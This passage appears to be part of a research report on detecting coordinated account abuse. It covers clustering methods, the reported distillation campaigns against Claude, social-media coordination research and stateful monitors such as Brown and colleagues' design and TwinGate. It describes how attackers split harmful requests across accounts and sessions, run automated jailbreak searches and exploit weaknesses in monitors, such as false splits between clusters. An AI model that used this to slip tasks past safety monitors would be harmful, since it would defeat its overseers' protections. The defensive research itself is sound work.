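3. For each pair of accounts, SynchroTrap divides the number of matching actions by the number of different actions that the two performed between them. If each account performed ten actions and eight match, the similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. If only one matches, it is 1 ÷ 19, or 0.05.
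4. It drops the pairs with low similarity and puts any accounts that a chain of remaining links connects into one cluster.

In one month at Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns, an average of about 1,700 each. Facebook's staff checked samples and judged over 99% of the detections correct. The campaigns were large and repetitive, and a group of three accounts would have been much harder to spot.

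SynchroTrap's approach suits AI services better than SybilRank's, because every request has a time, a network address and a text. The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same action. Two accounts that like the same page have taken the same action, but two parts of a distributed attack may share only a purpose. If the attacker's software hands each new task to whichever account is free, the accounts may never repeat each other. The provider then has to compare patterns of use, such as when accounts start and stop, how evenly they share the work, and which ones get busier after another is banned.

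Machine-like timing is also a weaker clue than it was on a social network in 2014, where users were expected to click by hand. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly deploy autonomous frameworks with several AI agents, but honest programmers run such agents too.

### How small errors join everyone together

SynchroTrap's last step chains links together, so if one link joins account A to B and another joins B to C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common. Chaining is useful because an actor may pay for some accounts with the same card and log in to others from the same machine, but it also magnifies errors.

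Among a million unrelated accounts, a rule that wrongly links only one pair in 100,000 gives each account about ten false links on average, because each can pair with 999,999 others. Those ten accounts lead to about 100 more, those to about 1,000, and within six or seven steps the chain reaches nearly every account.

If the errors fall at random, the share *S* of accounts in the largest cluster satisfies

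*S* = 1 − e<sup>−*cS*</sup>

where *c* is the average number of false links per account. An account stays outside the cluster only if none of its links leads there, and e<sup>−*cS*</sup> is the chance of that. With *c* = 10, only about 45 of the million accounts stay outside.

| False-link rate | Average false links per account | Largest cluster among a million unrelated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% of accounts |
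| 1 in 500,000 | 2 | about 80% of accounts |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | roughly 10,000 accounts |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.5 | a few dozen accounts |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | about seven accounts |

Chains of false links die out quickly only if accounts have fewer than one false link each on average, because each account then leads to less than one new account. The false-link rate a provider can tolerate therefore depends on how many accounts it has. With 100 million accounts, the average reaches one when 1 in 100 million pairs of accounts is falsely linked.

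Real clusters also pick up innocent accounts when the rate of false links is well below the turning point. If an attacker runs 5,000 accounts with an average of 0.1 false links each, about 500 innocent accounts join directly. The false links of those 500 bring in about 50 more, so roughly one account in ten in the cluster is innocent.

One remedy is to accept only stronger links, such as a card shared by few accounts. Another is to require two independent signals. In the earlier record linkage example, 1 in 100,000 pairs of accounts with different controllers shared a card, and 1 in 1,000 shared a network address. If these matches are independent, 1 in 100 million such pairs shares both, and the average account has 0.01 false links.

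Requiring both signals misses most pairs with the same controller, since only 30% share both (60% × 50%). This hardly matters for a large cluster. If matches fall at random, each of 20 accounts would still have about six true links, and chaining would have about a 98% chance of connecting all 20. With only three accounts, the chance is about 22%. Requiring two signals therefore makes small groups of attackers harder to detect, although it also protects innocent people.

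A provider can also require an account to link to more than one member of a cluster before adding it. Suppose a cluster already has 20 accounts, and the false-link rate is again 1 in 100,000. If one link is enough to join, about 200 of a million outside accounts will be added by mistake. If two links are needed, the expected number falls to about 0.02. A real member that shares a card with 60% of the others would still easily qualify.

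All these figures assume random errors. In practice, everyone in an office may match everyone else on several signals, so a second link adds little evidence of common control. Random errors merge all the accounts into one cluster, while errors concentrated within firms produce a cluster for each firm, and a single false link can then join two of those clusters. A provider can limit false merges by ignoring addresses that thousands of accounts share and by having someone check any link that is the only connection between two groups.

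### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but their terms of service generally forbid customers from distilling them to build a competing model. Distillation takes a huge number of answers, so anyone who does it covertly has good reason to use many accounts.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced each campaign to a company by comparing IP addresses, request metadata, and infrastructure. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

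| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic reported about the accounts | What pointed to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of varied types, using several access routes | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
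| MiniMax | over 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Moonshot's mix of account types made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. MiniMax's quick switch to a new model would be weak evidence on its own, because honest customers also try new models on the day they are released.

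Repeated prompts were another clue. In one example from Anthropic, the prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support each conclusion with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic saw hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. These services spread traffic over Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms, and replace each account that a provider bans. One of these services was the network of more than 20,000 accounts that also served unrelated customers. Those accounts belong in one cluster because one operator controlled them all, but the provider needs a separate way to divide the cluster's requests.

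In the September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The largest, attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba used two pools of accounts. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual cards and home internet addresses, so the usual links between accounts were weak. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correctly identified pool did not correspond to one company.

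Dividing Anthropic's totals by the number of accounts shows how differently the campaigns spread their work. These averages are approximate because some accounts may also have carried other traffic.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million a day | about 850 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning over ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
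| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests over ten days | 5,380 | nearly 300,000 | about 6 |

A check for unusually high activity might have caught Alibaba's accounts, but six requests a day is light use for a programmer. At that rate, the volume looks suspicious only after the provider groups the accounts.

Looking at the content of Moonshot's requests would not have helped much either, because they were real people's ordinary work. Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests from customers who thought they were using its own model, Kimi, and saving at least some of Claude's answers for training. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Anthropic could not have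 found those purchases by clustering accounts, because the exchanges came from the users of those apps and services.

Anthropic now requires some accounts to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those that fail. This check relies on a trusted authority of the kind Douceur described, but only for accounts already under suspicion. It also gives innocent customers who were wrongly placed in a cluster a way to keep their accounts.

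### What outsiders can check

The public evidence for these clusters is thin. Anthropic has published totals, types of evidence and a sample prompt, but no list of accounts, no description of the metadata and no estimate of how often it links accounts wrongly. The September report includes web domains and a network address that other companies can use to search for the fake dating apps, but nothing similar for the distillation campaigns. The clearest evidence that accounts were working together is the shared payments and synchronised traffic in DeepSeek's campaign, which made up less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February.

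Anthropic has good reason not to publish its signals, since doing so would help the companies avoid detection. But it also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Metadata that leads to named employees would be strong evidence if outsiders could see it. Outsiders can compare MiniMax's release dates with the reported timing, but they can't tell whether the 24,000 accounts include some belonging to unrelated people.

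In an advisory published on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

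The advisory supports Anthropic's account but is only partly independent of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies cite industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts, which sound much like Anthropic's own. The agencies also name models from several other American companies, which suggests they had other sources.

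At least one set of dates in the advisory conflicts with its list of targets. The agencies place DeepSeek's extraction between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. This may be only a drafting error, and it doesn't show that the accusation is false, but the dates are among the few details the public can verify.

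### Sharing signals between providers

Some campaigns can be understood only when two providers compare records. In one that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu, researchers wrote hacking challenges, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used Claude mainly to grade those solutions. Anthropic received the grading requests, and the other company received the challenges.

For this reason, the agencies want AI companies, cloud platforms and API aggregators to correlate their activity. They also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and account pools with similar timing. As eSecurity Planet points out, large businesses can produce some of the same signals, so volume alone doesn't establish malice.

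The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and SecureWorld reports that the companies are not supposed to tell the account holder. This recommendation is riskier when a cluster is wrong, because an innocent customer in the cluster would get worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal.

Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. SecureWorld argues that competing labs have no established mechanism for sharing at the level the agencies want. That is a little too strong, because members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats. The US government has also promised to help. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)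 reports that in April 2026 the White House science office accused mainly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models. RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked to China* lists sharing intelligence with AI companies among the proposed responses. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese labs much.

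A second provider's evidence is valuable only if it is independent. Suppose one provider puts the odds that a cluster belongs to a particular lab at 10 to 1. If a second provider has separate evidence that is 20 times as likely if the lab is responsible as if it isn't, the odds rise to 200 to 1. But if the second provider became suspicious only because the first had sent it a list of accounts, the odds stay at 10 to 1. Providers that exchange indicators therefore need to record where each indicator came from, or two of them can confirm the same mistake.

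## How is coordination told apart from a crowd doing the same thing?

Accounts that act alike may belong to one operator, or their owners may be reacting independently to the same news. Social media companies and academics have worked on telling the two apart for about a decade. They have an advantage over AI providers because posts are public and outsiders can test a method on campaigns that a platform has already exposed.

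### Judging deception instead of content

Facebook at first called the problem "false amplifiers". *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) quotes Facebook's definition of these as inauthentic accounts that act together to manipulate political discussions. By October 2019, Facebook had a policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour and had removed over 50 networks in a year, according to Gleicher's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019).

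Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a particularly sophisticated kind of deception. False identities must be central to it, and the operators must use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An older version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has dropped that condition, and it applies the policy in a way that is "agnostic of content or ideology".

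Content is a poor test of coordination because a campaign can spread true material. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, attributed to a Russian state-linked organisation, that repeatedly boosted genuine news articles around Armenia's June 2026 election. The people and media brands boosting the articles had false identities. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and a dormant account has no content for a filter to check.

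Meta takes down each network as a whole. But its policy lets it spare real people and communities whom the operators drew in.

Meta still reports these takedowns, though its list of threat reports shows quarterly editions until May 2025 and roughly half-yearly ones since. The August 2026 edition gives the number of accounts in many networks and shares some technical indicators, but its attribution is usually just a phrase such as "links to individuals in Russia".

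### Building a similarity network

Outside researchers can't see logins or devices, so they work from the posts. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out what has become the standard method, of which SynchroTrap is a special case:

1. Choose a behavioural trace, such as the web links that accounts share, based on a guess about what the campaign is doing.
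2. List which items each account used, and give popular items less weight.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. This produces a similarity network, in which a stronger link joins two accounts that behave more alike.
4. Drop the weaker links, for instance all but the top 0.5% or 1%, and treat accounts that are still joined as a group.

Suppose that, of 10,000 accounts, half shared news story A and half shared news story B. Only five shared obscure page X, and another five shared obscure page Y.

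| Account | Links that it shared |
|---|---|
| Mia | Story A, page X |
| Noor | Story B, page X |
| Oskar | Story A, page Y |

Mia has one link in common with Noor and one with Oskar. If every link counts equally, both pairs have a similarity of 0.5.

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, give an item the weight ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Each news story then weighs ln 3, or 1.1, and each obscure page weighs ln 2,001, or 7.6. To get the similarity of two accounts here, square the weight of the link they have in common and divide by 1.1² + 7.6² = 59, the sum of squares for each account. (This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical accounts and 0 for accounts with nothing in common.)

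- Mia and Noor: 7.6² ÷ 59 = 0.98
- Mia and Oskar: 1.1² ÷ 59 = 0.02

As with payment cards, a match on something rare is less likely to be a coincidence. If people chose links independently, Oskar would have had a 1 in 2 chance of sharing Mia's news story, while Noor would have had about a 1 in 2,500 chance of sharing Mia's obscure page. But one rare match is weak evidence of coordination, since any page shared by five people creates ten matching pairs. Researchers therefore exclude accounts with too little activity to judge. In a study of retweets about the Syrian civil war, Pacheco and colleagues excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets.

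Keeping a fixed percentage of links always flags some, even if nobody coordinated. In a network with a million links, for example, keeping the top 0.5% flags 5,000.

### Tests on known campaigns

Twitter, now X, used to publish the tweets of accounts it had removed for taking part in state-backed operations. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, used 49 million tweets from about 9,700 such accounts, in campaigns from China, Cuba, Egypt and the UAE, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. They compared these accounts with about 159,000 others that had used the same hashtags in the same periods. They tested five traces, first with the strict thresholds of earlier studies and then with those that worked best on the labelled data.

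| Trace | AUC, earlier thresholds | AUC, best thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Same web links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Same retweets | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Rapid retweets of the same accounts | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The strict thresholds were barely better than chance. For links and retweets, keeping the top 20% of connections instead of the top 0.5% worked best, but an investigator facing a new campaign has no labels for finding that setting.

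Combining traces helped more, raising the average AUC to 0.83. Luceri and colleagues joined two accounts if any of the five traces linked them, then scored each account by how well connected it was to other well-connected accounts. Shared links alone connected 94% of the Russian campaign accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while the combined network included at least 84% in every campaign.

These figures may overstate how well the method works. Twitter did not explain exactly how it identified the accounts, and if it relied on similar signals, the test partly measures agreement with Twitter's own detection. The campaign accounts also averaged about 5,100 tweets each, against about 80 for the comparison accounts, for which the collectors gathered at most 100 tweets each. An account with thousands of tweets has far more chances to match another account.

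### How much similarity would chance produce?

Silva and colleagues correct for activity with a chance baseline, an estimate of how similar two accounts would be if they had nothing to do with each other. The idea is to write every use of an item as a row with two columns, account and item, and then shuffle the item column. Each account keeps its level of activity and each item keeps its popularity, but any connection between particular accounts disappears. (Full shuffles of such large datasets take too long, so the researchers approximate them by random sampling.)

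They draw 100,000 chance similarities for each combination of activity levels and count how many are at least as high as the real one. If 99 are, the *p*-value is (99 + 1) ÷ (100,000 + 1), or about 0.001.

Correcting for how active accounts are can change whether a pair looks coordinated. In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce that much similarity less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but over 90% of the time for the more active pair. Two accounts with ten hashtag uses each typically reach a similarity of about 0.2 by chance, and two with 500 uses each reach more than 0.9.

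A low *p*-value for one pair still isn't proof of coordination, because about 8,000 of 800,000 unconnected pairs would fall below 0.01 by chance. Silva and colleagues therefore use the values only to rank accounts. Their best version multiplies a pair's *p*-values for retweets, hashtags and links, then multiplies the results across all of an account's partners.

Across nine labelled campaigns, this method had an average AUC of about 0.75. It was almost perfect on one Venezuelan campaign but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, where it usually ranked the comparison accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's. When the researchers instead counted each account's suspicious links, moving the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.001 made little difference, and results varied much more between campaigns. About half of the campaign accounts were too inactive to score.

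The shuffle ignores timing. Most methods account for it by linking two accounts only if they act within the same time window. Suppose 1,440 strangers repost a popular message at random moments during one day. One-minute windows would link about 720 pairs by chance, one-hour windows about 43,000, and a one-day window all 1,036,080.

Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested time windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 known campaigns. Short windows produced groups made up almost entirely of campaign accounts, but only when the campaign acted fast. A campaign from Egypt and the UAE appeared in over 80% of even the short windows, while an Armenian one hardly ever did. Longer windows caught slower campaigns but mixed in more ordinary users. Overlapping the windows, so that a boundary was less likely to separate two actions close together, made almost no difference.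 Panayiotou and colleagues measured the share of campaign accounts in groups only in windows where those accounts formed the majority of some group, so an investigator without labels should expect more mixed groups than their figures suggest.

### Fans, activists and breaking news

The baseline assumes people pick items at random from everything on offer. But fans of one band or members of one political movement share the same rare links at the same time because they care about the same thing, so a statistical test will correctly rule out chance as the explanation. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their method may mistake shared interests for coordination.

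Pacheco and colleagues looked for coordination in tweets from before the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest group they found on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on its users' behalf after gun deaths. The accounts were coordinated, but that doesn't mean their owners were fake. *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025) found that many apparently coordinated users behaved much like ordinary users with the same motivation. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) notes that sincere activists sometimes spread a state's messages without knowing it, so a group can contain both sincere and fake users.

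One way is to compare suspected accounts with real users instead of shuffled data. An earlier study had concluded that 13 states were coordinating their influence campaigns with one another. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) retested this conclusion by comparing the campaigns with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. They ran 197 tests on pairs of states and found no significant sign of coordination. The total number of retweets between the Egypt-UAE and Qatar campaigns had looked suspicious, but the comparison gave a *p*-value of 0.49.

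Another way to tell coordination from a crowd is to require several independent traces. Activists who share a cause will share its hashtags, links and retweets, so finding all three is little more evidence of coordination than finding one. Similarly, people in one office may share both a payment card and an address. A shared cause is a much weaker explanation if the activists' accounts also log in from one device.

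Evidence of deception distinguishes some cases that similarity can't. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) examined groups that all showed strong coordination. Some linked openly to identified organisations, which is consistent with ordinary campaigning. Others posted almost nothing original, copied templates and directed most of their retweets at a few accounts. The study calls the second pattern "more suggestive" of inauthentic activity, but says coordination signals can't establish whether activity is inauthentic.

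The remaining option is human investigation, which Pacheco and colleagues recommend for every suspicious group. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) likewise presents its classifier as a source of evidence for analysts, partly because the classifier's accuracy fell on legitimate communities and new kinds of campaign.

### When AI rewrites every message

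Copied text used to be an easy clue to coordination. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) set out to measure how much of this clue AI removes. They added synthetic campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to real messages from up to 195 channels on the messaging app Telegram, so they knew which channels were coordinated.

A detector of identical text found copied campaigns perfectly, but it did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.36 to 0.53) when a language model reworded each post. A detector of near-duplicate wording, which looks for shared words and word pairs, did better on reworded campaigns. In most tests its AUC was 0.86 to 0.93 for campaigns about named organisations and 0.74 to 0.80 for vaguer ones, though it dropped to 0.63 for a campaign of only five channels. The AUC of a detector of synchronised posting fell from at least 0.95 to about 0.5 when the posts were spread out over time.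 The best detector compared meaning. It converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the post's meaning, and looked for close matches within six hours. With four campaign posts per channel per day, it separated the campaigns from real channels almost perfectly, even when half the posts were in Russian and half in English.

It did poorly on quiet campaigns. With one vaguely worded campaign post per channel per day, the AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the hardest of these cases, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign also flagged about 17% of real channels. Many of those were news aggregators, which resemble each other because they relay the same sources.

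In these tests, when AI varied the wording, exact matching failed and near-duplicate matching worked less well. Matching by meaning struggled only when the campaign was also sparse. Text was already a weak signal in Luceri and colleagues' data, which ended in 2020, although they compared posts over a whole year rather than within a few hours.

Meta reports that every network of this kind in the August 2026 edition of its report used generative AI, and that it found them through behaviour, technical indicators and connections between accounts. Such networks can therefore be caught, but the report covers only the ones Meta found, so it doesn't show what share Meta catches.

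### From public posts to private prompts

On an AI service, the equivalent of a fan club is a class of students with one assignment. If 300 students paste in the same question on the evening before a deadline, they form 44,850 matching pairs. Weighting by rarity makes them look more suspicious, because a text used by 300 of a million accounts has a weight of 8.1, more than the obscure page in the earlier example. Shuffling doesn't help either, because it scatters the assignment across all million accounts and makes the real pattern look impossible by chance. A fairer baseline would be other classes, whose members also ask the same question on the same evening but otherwise use their accounts differently.

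Developers who start from the same public template produce a similar false signal. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) found the same problem with popular apps for posting on social media, which create "high incidental similarity", and used a shuffled baseline to correct for it. An AI provider could also remove the template's text before comparing the rest.

Meta's deception test only partly applies to AI accounts, because a person typing prompts under a pseudonym, unlike someone running a social media persona, may have no audience to mislead. Deceiving the provider is more relevant, for example by giving false sign-up details or opening a new account after a ban. Meta's policy also covers the equivalents on its own platforms. Students and developers have no need to deceive the provider in these ways, but people chasing free trials do, so such deception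 is better evidence that accounts are linked than that their work is harmful.

Outsiders also cannot repeat Pantè and colleagues' exercise on an AI provider's claims, because the prompts are private. A provider could instead measure its own errors, for example by running its method on the accounts of university classes that had agreed to take part and publishing how many students it mistook for a single actor.

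## Can requests be grouped by task when identity is unknown?

An attacker's accounts may have no cards, devices, addresses or timing in common, but the attacker still has to ask the model for whatever the attack needs. A provider can therefore group requests by task signature, regardless of who sent them, so that opening more accounts no longer splits the attack. However, unrelated users often ask for similar things, so false merges become the main problem.

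### Three kinds of signature

| Signature | What the requests share | Harmless example | Innocent people who match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical text | Wording, with small changes | One prompt for product descriptions, with a new product name each time | Students with the same assignment, users of a template |
| Similar meaning | The question, in different words | "How do I reset a router?" and "What restores my Wi-Fi box to factory settings?" | Everyone with a common question |
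| Shared goal | The project they serve, though their topics differ | Questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, all for one robot | People whose separate projects need the same knowledge |

Near-identical text is the easiest to find. In the distillation campaigns, hundreds of accounts sent slight variations of the same prompts. Researchers first built detectors for near-identical requests to protect image classifiers, programs that label pictures, because someone trying to fool one may send it thousands of slightly altered copies of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) stored a numerical summary of each incoming picture and flagged sequences of pictures that were too similar. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised that detector as weak against a persistent attacker with several accounts, and instead matched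 compact fingerprints of pictures from all users. Attackers have since found ways past both, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

Text is harder to handle than pictures. People can reword a request freely, while an altered picture stays close to the original, according to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that only attackers sent image classifiers many similar pictures, whereas honest users of a language model often send similar requests. A provider must therefore find a group of related text requests and then decide whether the group is harmful.

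A provider can match requests by meaning using embeddings, the lists of numbers used to catch reworded Telegram campaigns. Anthropic already clusters conversations in a similar way in Clio, its system for studying how people use Claude. But these embeddings may miss a shared goal. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress that the three questions in their robot example are not paraphrases of one another, even though the answers all serve one project.

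There are two ways to recognise a shared goal. Isak and Dressman have experts list the components of each attack. Liao and colleagues trained a small encoder, a model that produces embeddings, on tasks that a language model had split into questions. The training gave questions from the same task similar embeddings, whatever their wording.

They then mixed 2,005 questions from other split tasks into 50,000 questions that people had asked ChatGPT. For each of the 2,005, the encoder had to pick the stored question most likely to belong to the same task. The table shows how often its first choice was right.

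| Added to the 50,000 real questions | Encoder trained on goals | Four general-purpose encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 95.7% | 84.8–89.3% |
| 24 competing split tasks | 91.0% | 81.9–88.3% |
| Five look-alikes per question, from other tasks | 77.2% | 68.5–73.0% |

The general-purpose encoders did well against unrelated traffic, so the parts of a task usually resemble each other more than they resemble random chat. Look-alikes lowered accuracy far more than competing tasks did. A large provider stores so many requests that nearly every question will have natural look-alikes, so the last row is the most realistic. But that row doesn't show how much worse the encoders did on harmful tasks. When Liao and colleagues added both competing tasks and look-alikes, the encoders were right for 88–96% of questions from harmless tasks but only 51–62% of those from harmful ones.

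Liao and colleagues gave a language model each question with its closest matches and had it judge whether the group was harmful. On reworded questions, an 8-billion-parameter model caught 52% of those from harmful tasks given one match and 74% given five. About 91% of its flags were correct in both cases, though that share would be lower in real traffic.

### An online monitor for hacking campaigns

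The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 groups requests by meaning and adds a separate measure of suspicion. It runs while the model is in use, so it can refuse a request before the model answers. For each request:

1. A fast classifier scores the request for signs of hacking.
2. The monitor computes an embedding of the request and its recent context.
3. It compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster and assigns the request to the closest. If none is close enough, the request starts a new cluster.
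4. The cluster keeps its most suspicious entries and their scores, so weak evidence from many accounts accumulates in one place.
5. If the request or its cluster has gathered enough suspicion, a language model acts as judge. It reads a summary of the cluster and the most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses the request.

Suppose a provider reviews a single request if it scores at least 0.8, and a cluster once its scores total 2. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.4, would all pass on their own, but the fifth would bring their cluster to 2 and send it to the judge. Forty harmless requests scoring 0.05 each would also reach 2, so the provider can use the total only to choose which clusters the judge reads.

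The judge sees which session each entry came from, but not whose session it was. Brown and colleagues instruct it to treat evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one, and not to refuse requests merely for mentioning vulnerabilities or bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws). Even so, they warn in the same instructions that their policy is deliberately strict and can block legitimate defensive work.

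Comparing each request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. The judge is slow but runs on only a few clusters, so the extra delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues compared their design with a standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
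|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, looser threshold | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, looser threshold | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, either monitor would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations, and the stateful monitor catches about a fifth more campaigns than the standard one. With the looser thresholds, both catch the same share of campaigns, but the stateful monitor interrupts 43,000 harmless conversations per million and the standard one about 90,000.

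If ten campaigns were hidden among the million conversations, the stateful monitor would catch six or seven of them and interrupt more than 2,000 conversations for each one it caught. This estimate assumes that recall would not fall when attacks are so rare, which is unlikely. Brown and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

The monitor also caught campaigns earlier. At the looser threshold, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Early detection may matter as much as recall for a hacking campaign, because the later steps tend to do the most damage.

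### What happened when others rebuilt it

Sabolić and colleagues built their own version and tested it on ordinary chat with no attack under way. It blocked 3.5% of harmless real prompts, while a classifier that evaluated each prompt separately blocked 0.35%.

This seems to contradict Brown and colleagues, whose monitor caught more at the same false-positive rate. The results differ partly because the rebuilt version has no suspicion threshold. Any cluster that reaches five different prompts goes to the judge, however innocent the prompts look. If the judge labels the cluster harmful, the system refuses every later prompt that lands in it, so one wrong verdict can block everyone who asks about that topic. The rebuild also covered all kinds of harm, not just hacking, and Sabolić and colleagues left refining the judge's instructions to future work. Their result therefore shows the risk of using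 clusters in this way, but it is a poor estimate of how a tuned monitor would perform.

The rebuild was good at stopping automated searches for jailbreaks, in which a program keeps adjusting a prompt until the classifier lets it through. One program's success rate fell from 77% to zero and another's from 80% to 9%, because their many similar attempts landed in the same clusters. But Sabolić and colleagues also showed that attackers who adapt to the design can defeat it.

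### How red-teaming changed the monitor

Brown and colleagues had six red-teamers attack successive versions of their monitor for two months. The red-teamers could see its clusters and scores, and produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. One of the two weaknesses they exposed was a false split, where evidence from a single attack sometimes ended up in several neighbouring clusters, none of which looked suspicious enough for prompt review. The monitor now evaluates a set of related clusters together.

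The other weakness was that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and made later harmless requests look more suspicious, which caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the remaining entries by suspicion and shows the judge only the top ones. This resembles the ranked buffers that worked well for single users.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks during the exercise, although it was not designed to. The red-teamers reused variants of their attempts across sessions, even after changing user IDs, so the judge could compare several versions. The judge flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer, so the extra information came from combining sessions.

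### TwinGate and its two encoders

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the provider sees only a stream of text, with no accounts, sessions or addresses, and the parts of an attack may have little meaning in common. The system makes every decision by comparing embeddings and uses no language-model judge.

Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million requests to train and test the encoder. It includes about 604,000 unconnected harmless requests, 251,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. The same three language models split both the harmless and the harmful tasks into parts, so the encoder could not tell them apart by writing style. The researchers kept a harmful task only if each part looked safe by itself and the combined answers were rated as both harmful and usable. They set aside a tenth of the data for testing, with no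 task in both the training and test sets.

TwinGate's name refers to its two encoders. One is an ordinary encoder that Sun and colleagues left unchanged, or "frozen", and it compares the literal meaning of requests. They trained the other to bring parts of the same harmful task close together. For each new request:

1. The frozen encoder looks for a stored request with almost the same meaning. If it finds one, TwinGate copies the earlier decision.
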